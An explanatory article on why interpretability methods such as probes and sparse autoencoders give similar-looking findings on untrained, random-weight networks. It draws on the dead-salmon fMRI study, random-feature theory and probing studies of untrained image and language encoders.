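# Interpretable-looking structure in random and untrained neural networks

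## What an untrained network is and why it serves as a control

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its methods turn the network's internal numbers into readable findings, such as that one unit responds to faces or that a layer encodes which words are verbs. When researchers apply these methods to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, they often get findings that look much the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists published cases for most major families of methods. How worrying this is depends on what a random network does to its input, which is more than the word "random" suggests.

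### A network before training

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero:

h = φ(Wx + b)

The numbers in h are the layer's activations, which are the input to the next layer. Training adjusts W and b in many small steps until the last layer's output is close to what the designers want.

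Before training starts, each weight is usually drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, and the offsets are set to zero. If the weights also started at zero, all the units in a layer would compute the same thing and receive the same corrections. A unit with n inputs adds up n random terms, so the variance of its sum is n times the variance of one weight times the mean square of the inputs. If the weights vary too much, activations grow from layer to layer until they overflow; if they vary too little, activations shrink to nothing. Common rules therefore set the variance of a weight to 1/n, or to 2/n where φ sets negative inputs to zero. These rules depend on the size of the layer and not on the data.

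A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer computes something from the stream (partly by attention, which brings in information from other positions) and adds the result back. In an untrained transformer the embeddings are random too, but a token has the same embedding every time it occurs.

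An untrained network transforms its input with a fixed function that no data has shaped. The function is chosen at random, but once the weights are set, the same sentence produces the same activations on every run.

Functions picked this way destroy surprisingly little information about their inputs. Take a random matrix W with m rows whose entries come from a bell curve with variance 1/m. For any two inputs x and y, the squared distance between Wx and Wy equals, on average over draws of W, the squared distance between x and y. The typical relative error is √(2/m), or about 6% for a layer of 512 units. W therefore roughly preserves which inputs are close together and which are far apart, though φ then distorts the distances somewhat. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers map different token sequences to different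 internal representations, both at initialization and after training. In principle, then, someone could recover the whole text from the activations of an untrained model. The theorem does not guarantee that a simple method can read this information, so that has to be tested by experiment.

An "untrained" network can also be made in more than one way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) worked with Pythia, a family of language models whose makers also published the weights from before the first training step. One of their controls was that initial model. For another, they took the trained model and replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Training can change the overall size of the weights, and matching the mean and variance removes that difference between the control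 and the trained model. They made one version with the embeddings randomized too and another with the trained embeddings left in place. The second version has random layers but keeps whatever the embeddings learned in training.

### The methods

A **probe** is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a property of the input. To test whether layer 6 of a language model represents parts of speech, a researcher records the layer's activations for thousands of words, trains a linear classifier to predict labels such as "noun" and "verb" from them, and measures its accuracy on words it wasn't trained on. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about parts of speech, but does not show whether the network uses that information.

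A **sparse autoencoder** is a wide network with one hidden layer, trained to reconstruct a model's activations using only a few hidden units, called **latents**, at a time. In the main experiments of Heap and colleagues, the hidden layer was 64 times as wide as the activation vector, and only 32 latents could be active at once. Researchers hope this limit splits the vector into parts that each represent one thing, so that one latent is active on legal language, for example, and another on the names of rivers.

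Autoencoders of this size have too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model explain them and grade the explanations with an **auto-interpretability score**. The language model first reads passages on which a latent is strongly active and writes an explanation. In the variant that Heap and colleagues mostly used, a language model then sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges, using only the explanation, whether the latent is active on those tokens. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score measures how predictable a latent is, so a latent can score very well for an uninteresting reason, such as being active only on the word "the".

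A **saliency map** is a heat map laid over an input, usually an image, that highlights the parts that most affect the network's output. The simplest kind measures how much the score for "dog" would change if a given pixel changed slightly, and repeats this for every pixel.

A **circuit** is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. To test the claim, they disable everything outside the subset and check whether the network still shows the behaviour.

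### What the comparison can show

Suppose one of these methods returns a finding on a trained network, and someone proposes that the network learned the structure in question. How far the finding supports the proposal depends on how likely the same finding would have been without any learning:

odds of learning after the finding = odds before × P(finding if learned) / P(finding if not learned)

Most interpretability papers focus on the top of that fraction. Running the method on an untrained network of the same design gives an estimate of the bottom. If the method returns the finding for 95% of networks that learned the structure and 90% of networks that learned nothing, the fraction is 1.06, and the finding barely changes the odds that a network learned the structure. The untrained network serves here as a null model, a system known to lack the property under study. When findings come in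 degrees, as accuracies do, learning should be judged by the trained network's margin over the untrained one, because its margin over guessing can be large for reasons unrelated to training.

When a method gives similar results on trained and untrained networks, those results don't show that training produced what the method found. The trained network may still have learned something that the method can't detect, just as a bathroom scale can't distinguish muscle from fat. The finding may also be correct as a description of the input or the architecture. Heap and colleagues make this point about their own experiments, in which sparse autoencoders got similar auto-interpretability scores on trained and random transformers. A random network still performs a basic computation, such as passing on the sparse structure of its input, and a sparse autoencoder may accurately capture that computation.

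### The dead salmon

The best-known null model of this kind comes from brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, a proxy for nerve activity, in a grid of small boxes called voxels. A full volume can contain 130,000 voxels, and the standard analysis runs a separate statistical test on each.

In 2009 the psychologist Craig Bennett and three colleagues presented a poster about a brain scan of a dead salmon. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, they had scanned the salmon as a test object before a study of people, after scanning a pumpkin and a Cornish game hen. Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009) quotes Bennett explaining that he returned to the data while helping a colleague with a talk on false positives, when he suggested looking for "active" voxels in the fish.

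The team had given the salmon the task they planned for their human subjects. In the scanner, they showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked which emotion the person in each picture must be feeling. In their paper, Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe 48 photographs shown in 12 blocks of ten seconds, each followed by twelve seconds of rest. Their earlier poster of the same title gives 15 photographs. They then tested whether each voxel's signal was higher during the photographs than during rest, using a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels. Similar thresholds were common in published work.

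The analysis found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. The poster *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports 16 significant voxels out of 8,064.

At a threshold of 0.001, a voxel with no real response still passes one time in a thousand, so 8,064 such voxels yield about eight false positives on average. If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.999^8064, or more than 99.9%. Requiring the voxels that pass to form clusters helps less than it seems to, because routine smoothing of the images correlates neighbouring voxels, so false positives also occur in clusters.

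Standard corrections for multiple comparisons make the significance threshold stricter to account for the number of tests. One type limits the probability of any false positive in the volume, and another limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. Bennett and colleagues applied both, and no voxel remained significant at the usual 5% level or at 25%. Every major software package already included these corrections, but between 60% and 75% of the fMRI studies in the five journals the team checked for 2008 had used them.

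People often cite the salmon as proof that fMRI does not work. The Ig Nobel Prize it won in 2012 added to that impression. The prize citation, reprinted in Improbable Research's *Statistics lessons from a dead salmon* (2025), credits the team with showing that brain researchers "can see meaningful brain activity anywhere", but omits that no activity remained after correction. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) blame the paper's only figure, which shows the result before correction but not after. The original data have since been lost, so they scanned another dead salmon, this time with a flashing checkerboard as the stimulus. Clusters again appeared without the correction and disappeared with it.

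### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea to neural networks and builds a statistical test on it. The paper uses "dead salmon" to mean an explanation produced by running a complete analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its small demonstration uses BERT, a language model from 2018, with all its weights random. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked in every layer for components that correlated with whether the review was positive. Without correction for multiple comparisons, a number of components passed p < 0.05. As in the salmon study, the correction would probably remove these results.

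They also trained a probe on the same activations, and it predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. This result differs from the salmon's because the activations of a random BERT depend completely on the sentence, whereas nothing in the salmon's tissue depended on the photographs. The salmon's signal was noise, and the finding disappeared once the threshold accounted for the number of tests. In a random BERT, each word has its own random vector, and random vectors in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so a probe can easily learn that the vector for "dreadful" goes with bad reviews. More data strengthens such a finding. According to the same paper, untrained layers score high on parts of speech because much of the information is already readable in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

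The salmon and the random network both support the inference that a finding which appears without a mechanism is no evidence for that mechanism, but the remedies differ. A better threshold was enough to fix the salmon result. The random network's result can pass any threshold, because its activations do carry information about part of speech. The mistake is to conclude that the network learned to encode it.

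Heap and colleagues also ran a control closer to the fish. They took a trained model and replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence, so that no word had a consistent vector. This cut the model's link to the text, and auto-interpretability scores fell nearly to chance even though all the trained layers were still in place.

### Three sources of structure

If training did not put the structure there, something else did, and there are three candidates.

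Text and images already contain many regularities before a network processes them. "The" is almost always an article, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. A function that keeps different inputs distinct will preserve many of these regularities. For sparse autoencoders, Heap and colleagues suspect that language may already consist of a great many features, only a few of which are present at a time, and that random layers may largely preserve this arrangement.

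A network's architecture is chosen by its designers and affects what the network computes even before training. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides the same small filters across the whole picture, so even random filters produce maps that follow the picture's layout. In a transformer, the residual stream carries each token's embedding through the layers. An architecture may also add structure of its own. One of two hypotheses that Heap and colleagues consider is that random layers sharpen sparse structure, or even create it from inputs that have none. They do not claim to have settled which hypothesis is right.

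Probes and autoencoders have adjustable parameters, and a search for circuits tries many candidates, so these methods can find a fit by chance. A linear probe on activations with d dimensions can separate any labelling of up to d + 1 points, unless the points happen to line up in some special way. The standard BERT has 768 dimensions, so a probe could fit 300 film-review sentences perfectly even if the labels had been assigned by coin toss. A probe's accuracy on its own training data is therefore not evidence of structure in the network, but testing on held-out sentences exposes this kind of chance fit. The risk is harder to bound for circuits and causal explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that when the evidence does not single out one explanation, the chance of finding a spurious one that fits grows with the number and complexity of the candidates. The salmon result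 is an example of a chance fit, since the fish did not respond to the photographs and the analysis had 8,064 chances to find an apparent response.

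## Classifiers on random image features, and why they work

Researchers can test how useful a random network's output is by freezing the network's weights and training only a linear classifier on that output. Computer vision researchers did this years before interpretability researchers adopted such classifiers as probes. They wanted to know how much of an image recognizer's accuracy came from learning its features, the quantities it computes from a picture before the final classification. Random features performed almost as well as learned ones on small datasets but much worse on large collections of photographs, and the mathematics of random features explains much of the difference.

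### Object recognition with random filters

*What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun, 2009) tests convolutional networks on Caltech-101, a set of web photographs of 101 kinds of object. The usual protocol allows only 30 training images per kind, and convolutional networks had done badly with so few. Guessing gives about 1% accuracy, and LeCun reports in *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (2009) that a network trained in the ordinary way reached 29.0%, compared with 64.6% for a rival system with hand-designed features.

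The best version of their network has two stages with the same steps. Each filter, a small grid of weights, produces a map of how well every patch of the image matches it. Rectification replaces each response with its absolute value. Local contrast normalization subtracts the average of the surrounding responses and divides by their spread. Pooling then averages each map over blocks, so that a small shift of the object has little effect on the output. The two stages turn the image into 4,096 numbers, which a linear classifier uses to assign the category.

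The team compared random filters with filters learned from unlabelled images. In each case they either froze the filters or went on to train the whole network on the labels. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010), in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, give the accuracies:

| Steps after the filters | Random filters, frozen | Learned filters, frozen | Random start, then full training | Learned start, then full training |
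|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectification, normalization, average pooling | 62.9% | 63.7% | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| Rectification, average pooling | 33.7% | 46.7% | 59.5% | 60.5% |
| Normalization, maximum pooling | 37.6% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Average pooling only | 8.8% | 9.1% | 29.7% | 32.0% |

With every step in place, frozen random filters come within 2.6 percentage points of the best trained network. Without normalization the gap grows to 27 points, so the benefit of learning depends heavily on the architecture around the filters. Frozen random filters in the best architecture are about twice as accurate as fully trained filters in the simplest one.

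Rectification matters because a filter typically gives positive responses on one side of an edge and negative responses on the other, and these cancel when averaged over a block. The average of their absolute values instead measures how much of the filter's pattern the block contains. In *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (written in 2011), Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2016) found that normalization also helps, by keeping more information about the image in the final maps. They reached 70.6% on Caltech-101 with better training and linked the earlier success of random filters to datasets with very few labels.

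### What a random filter responds to

Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, looked for the explanation in the architecture. They analysed a simplified stage, in which a filter slides over an image region x and a pooling unit adds up the squares of its responses. Any image region is a sum of striped wave patterns that differ in spacing, direction and position. If the filter wraps around at the region's edges, the pooling unit's activation is, up to a constant,

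p(x) = Σ |F(ω)|² · |X(ω)|²

The sum runs over all spacings and directions ω, and |F(ω)| and |X(ω)| are the strengths of the stripes with spacing and direction ω in the filter and in the region. Among regions of equal total strength, a region containing only the filter's strongest stripes gives the highest activation. A random filter looks like noise, but some stripes are always stronger in it than others, so its pooling unit responds most strongly to a particular spacing and direction. The formula doesn't include the position of the stripes, so moving them leaves the activation unchanged. Filters in real networks usually don't wrap around, but Saxe and colleagues proved that striped inputs are still nearly optimal when the region is large compared with the filter.

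They tested this account on 11 architectures, using greyscale versions of NORB (photographs of toys in five categories) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Each convolutional network had a counterpart with a different random filter at every position, so the argument above does not apply to the counterpart. The counterparts scored 3.8 points lower on NORB and 1.5 points lower on CIFAR-10, but still clearly beat a linear classifier on the raw pixels. Sliding the same filter across the image therefore explains only part of what random features add.

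On greyscale CIFAR-10, the classifier on raw pixels reached 28.2% accuracy, the best random network 53.2% and the best trained network 59.5%. The best random network therefore achieved about 80% of the best trained network's gain over raw pixels. Some trained networks scored lower than random networks with better filter and pooling sizes.

On the full NORB dataset, a network with random weights reached 95.2%, ahead of the 94.4% that the 2009 team had reported for a trained convolutional network but behind the record of 97.2%. Saxe and colleagues adapted its architecture from a trained network that had scored 96.1%, so they started with a design already known to suit the data. They made it convolutional and tripled the number of filter maps. They recommend that researchers routinely report random-weight scores to separate the architecture's contribution from the learning algorithm's.

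### From digits to photographs

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, brought the same measurement into interpretability. They used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and placed a probe before and after each convolution, nonlinearity and pooling step. Before the network was trained, the probes' error on test images fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the random layers. The largest drop came at the first ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. After training, the error fell at almost every step.

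The random layers already remove three quarters of the errors made on raw pixels, so someone who probed only the trained network might wrongly credit training with the whole improvement.

The gap is wider on datasets harder than MNIST. Xue and Roshan (2018), in *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks*, applied up to 100,000 random filters to each image, kept only the sign of each response and averaged the signs over the image. A linear classifier trained on these averages reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST, 76.4% on CIFAR-10 in colour and 53.3% on CIFAR-100.

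Modern trained networks do far better. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) reported 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100 for a transformer first trained on about 300 million other images. The classifier on random features misclassifies 23.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images, nearly fifty times the transformer's 0.5%. The extra training images make the comparison unequal, but benefiting from more images is one of the advantages of learning features, since a frozen random layer stays the same however many are available.

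ImageNet, with more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, is harder still for random features. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues froze random weights in the lower layers of a network and trained the layers above. Accuracy dropped quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more. They suggest that the trained networks in the 2009 experiments overfitted the small Caltech-101 dataset, which made random filters look better by comparison.

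### Counting what a linear classifier can separate

Part of the success of random features has nothing to do with images. A linear classifier can separate more labellings when it has more features, and in 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many more. Take N points and give each one of two labels, which can be done in 2^N ways. Let d be the number of weights the classifier can adjust, including its offset. If the points are in general position, meaning that they do not line up in any special way, the number of labellings the classifier can reproduce without error is

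C(N, d) = 2 · Σ binom(N − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

The formula comes from adding points one at a time. Suppose a classifier separates some labelling of N points, and we add another point. The classifier's boundary leaves the new point on one side or the other, so at least one label for it works. Both labels work only if a boundary that separates the old points can also pass exactly through the new one, since a slight nudge then moves the new point to either side. Passing through a given point uses up one adjustable weight. Therefore

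C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

and starting from C(1, d) = 2, this rule builds up the sum above.

Four points have 16 possible labellings. With one feature and an offset (d = 2), the points lie on a line and the classifier can produce 8 of these labellings. With two features (d = 3), the points lie in a plane and it can produce 14. With three features (d = 4), it can produce all 16.

If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no straight line can separate are XOR and its reverse. XOR, short for "exclusive or", labels a corner 1 when exactly one of its coordinates is 1, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) get the label 1, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) get 0. A line can't separate the two labels because each occupies two opposite corners.

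One random ReLU unit can supply the missing dimension. Suppose its weights happen to be 1 and −1, so that it computes h = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Then h is 1 at the corner (1, 0) and 0 at the other three. A linear classifier that receives h along with x₁ and x₂ can compute

2h − x₁ + x₂

which is 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 at the other two corners. This is XOR.

Weights of 1 and −1 keep the arithmetic simple, but any unit without an offset works if its two weights have opposite signs, which happens in half of all random draws. With ten random units, the chance that none of them works is 1 in 1,024. The unit must be nonlinear, because a random linear combination of x₁ and x₂ leaves the four corners in a plane. This fits the MNIST result, where the biggest drop in error came at the ReLU after the convolution. The convolution is linear, so it cannot make a linear probe more powerful.

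Cover's count also shows how easily a wide random layer can fit its training data. Divided by 2^N, the count equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. This probability is 1 when N is at most d and one half when N = 2d. For large d, it falls to almost zero soon after N passes 2d. With 4,096 features and about 3,000 training images, the Caltech-101 classifier could have fitted scrambled labels too, if the images were in general position. The count doesn't distinguish sensible labels from scrambled ones, so it cannot explain why the classifier classified 62.9% of new images correctly.

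### Distances and kernels

A classifier can label new images correctly if images of the same kind lie close together in its feature space. The effect of a random layer on the distances between images therefore matters.

A random matrix roughly preserves the distance between any one pair of inputs. In 1984 the mathematicians William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that one linear map can preserve all the distances in a dataset at once. For N points and a tolerance ε, there is a map W into m dimensions, with m proportional to log(N)/ε², such that every pair x and y satisfies

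(1 − ε) ‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖Wx − Wy‖² ≤ (1 + ε) ‖x − y‖²

A common proof picks W at random. For one pair, the ratio of the new squared distance to the old one is an average of m independent squared draws from a bell curve, and the chance that it differs from 1 by more than ε shrinks exponentially with m. There are only about N²/2 pairs, so a modest m makes it unlikely that any pair's ratio is off by more than ε. For 10,000 photographs of any resolution, 2,660 dimensions keep all 50 million squared distances within 20% of their original values with a probability above 99%.

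The lemma explains why random projections do little harm, but not why random features work better than pixels, since any linear classifier on Wx is also a linear classifier on x. The improvement comes from the nonlinearity, and kernels describe its effect.

A kernel k(x, y) is a measure of similarity between two inputs. A kernel method predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training example, which becomes expensive when there are many examples. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht replaced this computation with D random features of the form

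zᵢ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where the entries of wᵢ come from a bell curve and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 2π. To compare two inputs, multiply each feature of x by the same feature of y and add up the products. Averaged over bᵢ, each product depends only on the difference x − y. Averaged over wᵢ as well, the sum equals exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), which is the popular Gaussian kernel. It is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. A linear classifier on the random features therefore approximates a kernel method, and the error in each similarity shrinks like 1/√D.

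A wide layer of random ReLU units has a kernel too, which Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul derived in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009). If θ is the angle between two inputs, in radians, then up to a constant

k(x, y) = (‖x‖ ‖y‖ / π) · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

For inputs of length 1, the similarity is 1 when they are identical, 0.61 at 60 degrees, 0.32 at 90 degrees and 0 when they point in opposite directions. A linear classifier on the raw inputs uses cos θ instead, which is 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 at the same angles. The ReLU kernel's power series in cos θ includes a squared term. Since cos θ equals x · y for these inputs, that term contains products of pairs of coordinates, which XOR requires.

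Under the same formula, two inputs at right angles have a similarity of 0.32 after one random layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Each layer makes different inputs more alike, so a readout has to rely on ever smaller differences. This may be one reason deep random networks do poorly on ImageNet, although those networks also contain convolutions and pooling, which the formula leaves out. In Xue and Roshan's experiments, which used the sign function instead of a ReLU, adding a second random layer of 5×5 filters lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 76.4% to 70.1%.

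### Surviving, being readable and generalizing

When a probe scores well on a random network, three claims are easy to confuse: that the activations retain information about the label, that a linear readout can extract it, and that the readout works on new inputs.

The weakest claim is that information about the image survives in the features. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that no layer can add information about the input to what the raw image already contains. They illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

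A linear classifier can do better on a later layer's features than on an earlier layer's, even though the later layer cannot contain more information about the input. In the XOR example, no straight line separates the classes in the original coordinates, but a linear classifier can separate them after a fixed random function transforms those coordinates. A wide enough random layer guarantees that a linear classifier can separate the training examples.

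Generalization depends on how well the kernel matches the labels. Every kernel has a set of basic functions, its eigenfunctions, each with a weight λᵢ that measures how strongly the kernel favours it. Any way of labelling the inputs is a mixture of these functions. In *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2023), Simon, Dickens and colleagues show that kernel regression on n examples recovers, on average, approximately the fraction

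Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

of the i-th function, where κ is a number that falls as n grows. The fractions for all the functions add up to at most n, so the examples set a fixed budget. If the labels consist mainly of functions with large weights, a small budget goes a long way. If they depend on functions with small weights, the classifier can fit every training example and still fail on new ones.

This gives another way to read the Caltech-101 table. Rectification, normalization and pooling changed the kernel while the filters stayed random. Pooling, for instance, makes a picture and a slightly shifted copy more similar, and the two nearly always show the same object. The designers had built knowledge about photographs into the architecture, which made the random filters more useful for classification.

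Width matters because a finite random layer only approximates its kernel. Xue and Roshan found that as they added filters, training accuracy soon reached 100% while test accuracy kept rising. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari showed in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2022) that accuracy is limited by the number of features or the number of examples, whichever is much smaller. Past a certain width, adding more random units therefore barely improves accuracy unless there is also more data.

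### Where learned features win

Random features cannot efficiently solve a larger version of the XOR problem, in which each input consists of 1,000 independent coin tosses and the label is the XOR of two of them. The other 998 tosses are irrelevant, but nothing in the data marks them as such.

A random ReLU layer treats all 1,000 coordinates alike, so its kernel gives the same weight to each of the 499,500 possible pairs. The recovered fractions for these pairs are equal and add up to at most n, the number of training examples, so the readout recovers at most n/499,500 of the pair that matters. With 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, that is about 10%. Recovering 90% would take at least 450,000 examples. This limit applies even to an infinitely wide random layer, so adding units does not remove it.

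Training the first layer removes the symmetry because the network can increase its weights on the two coordinates that predict the label. In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks with near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2024), Margalit Glasgow proved that a standard form of gradient training can learn this XOR problem with d coordinates from a number of examples that grows like d, ignoring logarithmic factors. With random features, the number grows like d².

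Some functions are hard to approximate with random features, even with unlimited data. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019), Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir showed that random features can approximate a single ReLU unit only if their number, or the size of the readout's weights, grows exponentially with the input dimension. A network that learns its weights can represent the same function with one unit.

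These theorems assume idealized inputs, such as independent coin tosses or draws from a bell curve. Random features work better on photographs. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a few broad patterns account for most of the variation between images, and a kernel needs relatively few examples to learn labels that depend on those patterns. The theory therefore explains why a gap exists but does not predict its size on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

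A random network's probing score therefore depends on the property being probed as well as on the network. A property that tracks broad patterns in the input will give a high random baseline, which leaves a trained network little room to exceed it. A property that depends on a particular combination of a few inputs among many will usually give a low baseline. High probe accuracy on a trained network is then much better evidence of learning, provided the researcher measured the random baseline with the same probe and number of examples.

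## Probes on untrained language encoders and game models

In 2018 and 2019, several groups of language researchers ran probes on encoders with random, untrained weights. An encoder turns a sentence into one or more vectors. Probes on trained encoders had accurately predicted tense, parts of speech and sentence structure, which suggested that the encoders had learned some grammar. On many of the same tasks, probes on the untrained encoders scored only slightly lower, and on a few they scored higher.

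### Sentence encoders with random weights

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, built ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences taken from books. The probe receives one vector per sentence and predicts a property of that sentence, such as which of 1,000 words it contains, whether its main verb is in the past or present tense, or whether two adjacent words have been swapped.

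Their best encoders were LSTMs, networks that read text word by word and update a hidden state from the current word and the previous state. Two LSTMs read the sentence in opposite directions, and the encoder keeps the highest value that each unit reaches anywhere in the sentence. In the untrained version the LSTM weights are random, but the word vectors it reads are not. They come from fastText, a set of embeddings already trained on a large amount of text. For comparison, the team also probed a plain average of these word vectors. The table gives percentages correct:

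| Task | Most common answer | Average of word vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained to translate into German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 |
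| Two adjacent words swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 |
| Two clauses swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 |
| One word replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 |

The trained encoder's 90.5% on tense is weak evidence that it learned about tense from translation, because the untrained encoder scores 89.2% and the average of the word vectors scores within a tenth of a point of that. Conneau and colleagues attribute these similar scores to redundancy in the sentences. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs, and the word embeddings already encode tense, so the main verb's tense can be predicted from their average.

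Training can also remove information. A probe can identify the words in a sentence much more accurately from the untrained LSTM's encoding than from the translation encoder's, presumably because learning to translate discards details that a random encoder keeps.

Averaging word vectors discards word order, so the average scores at chance on detecting swapped words. The untrained LSTM scores 20 points above chance because it multiplies its state by the same random matrix at each step, so a word's effect on the state depends on how far back it occurred. A random convolutional encoder from the same study did worse than the average of the word vectors on most tasks, so random weights alone don't guarantee a good score.

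The last row is harder to explain. The replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence, so knowing positions should not help, and Conneau and colleagues suspected some other bias in the architecture. But the result looks fragile. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) ran the same task with different word vectors and got 49.7% from a random LSTM and at most 54.5% from trained encoders. They warn that padding and pooling details can favour one encoder over another, but do not connect this to the discrepancy.

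Their main experiment measured how much trained encoders gain on practical tasks such as judging sentiment, sorting questions by type and recognizing paraphrases. The simplest of their three random encoders multiplies every word vector eᵢ by one random matrix W and pools the results, by averaging them or by taking the maximum of each entry:

h = pool(We₁, We₂, …, Weₙ)

The other two random encoders were an LSTM and an echo state network, a recurrent network with its weights scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades. Wieting and Kiela trained only a linear classifier on top. Across ten tasks, the trained encoder InferSent beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder on average. These averages somewhat favor the random encoders, because Wieting and Kiela picked the best of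 the three for each task and SkipThought used older word vectors.

The number of dimensions in the vector accounts for part of the result. On question types, the average of 300-dimensional word vectors reached 81.5%, a random projection to 4,096 dimensions reached 88.8%, and InferSent, which also has 4,096 dimensions, reached 90.8%. Most of InferSent's lead of more than nine points over the plain average comes from giving the classifier more dimensions, so comparing only those two would overstate the effect of training.

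### Tagging words with an untrained LSTM

All of these encoders used trained word vectors. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) instead used an untrained LSTM with random word vectors and random weights, and probed its state at each word. One probe predicts the word's part of speech from 45 tags. Another predicts its supertag, one of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. For example, a verb with an object gets a different supertag from a verb without one.

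The probes were trained on about 40,000 sentences of newspaper text, then on 10% of them, then on 1%. The simplest baseline is a lookup table that gives each word the tag it most often had in the probe's training data. The trained model below is a pair of language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, trained on 63 million sentences. Both LSTM columns give first-layer accuracy.

| Task and share of probe data | Lookup table | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM | Gap between LSTMs |
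|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% | 3.0 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 5.5 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 20.3 |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% | 7.6 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% | 13.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% | 23.0 |

The lookup table does well on part-of-speech tagging because most English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognize the word gets about 90% right. The rest depend on context. For example, "run" is a noun in "the run" and a verb in "they run". With all the probe training data, the untrained LSTM closes more than half the gap between the lookup table and the trained model on both tasks, although it has learned nothing about context.

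Zhang and Bowman attribute the untrained LSTM's results to memorization by the probe. The LSTM's state contains the current word's vector and scrambled information about the words around it. Given a million labelled words, a probe can learn which combinations go with which tags. With 1% of the data, it has seen too few combinations and scores below the lookup table. The trained model loses only two points on parts of speech, which suggests that its states group words by grammatical role and that a probe needs only a few hundred sentences to label the groups.

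They tested this explanation by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from a model's state at the current word. The untrained LSTM did better on this task than every trained model. If identifying neighbours were enough for good tagging, the untrained LSTM would also have been the best tagger. The trained models tagged better, so their advantage must come from something else.

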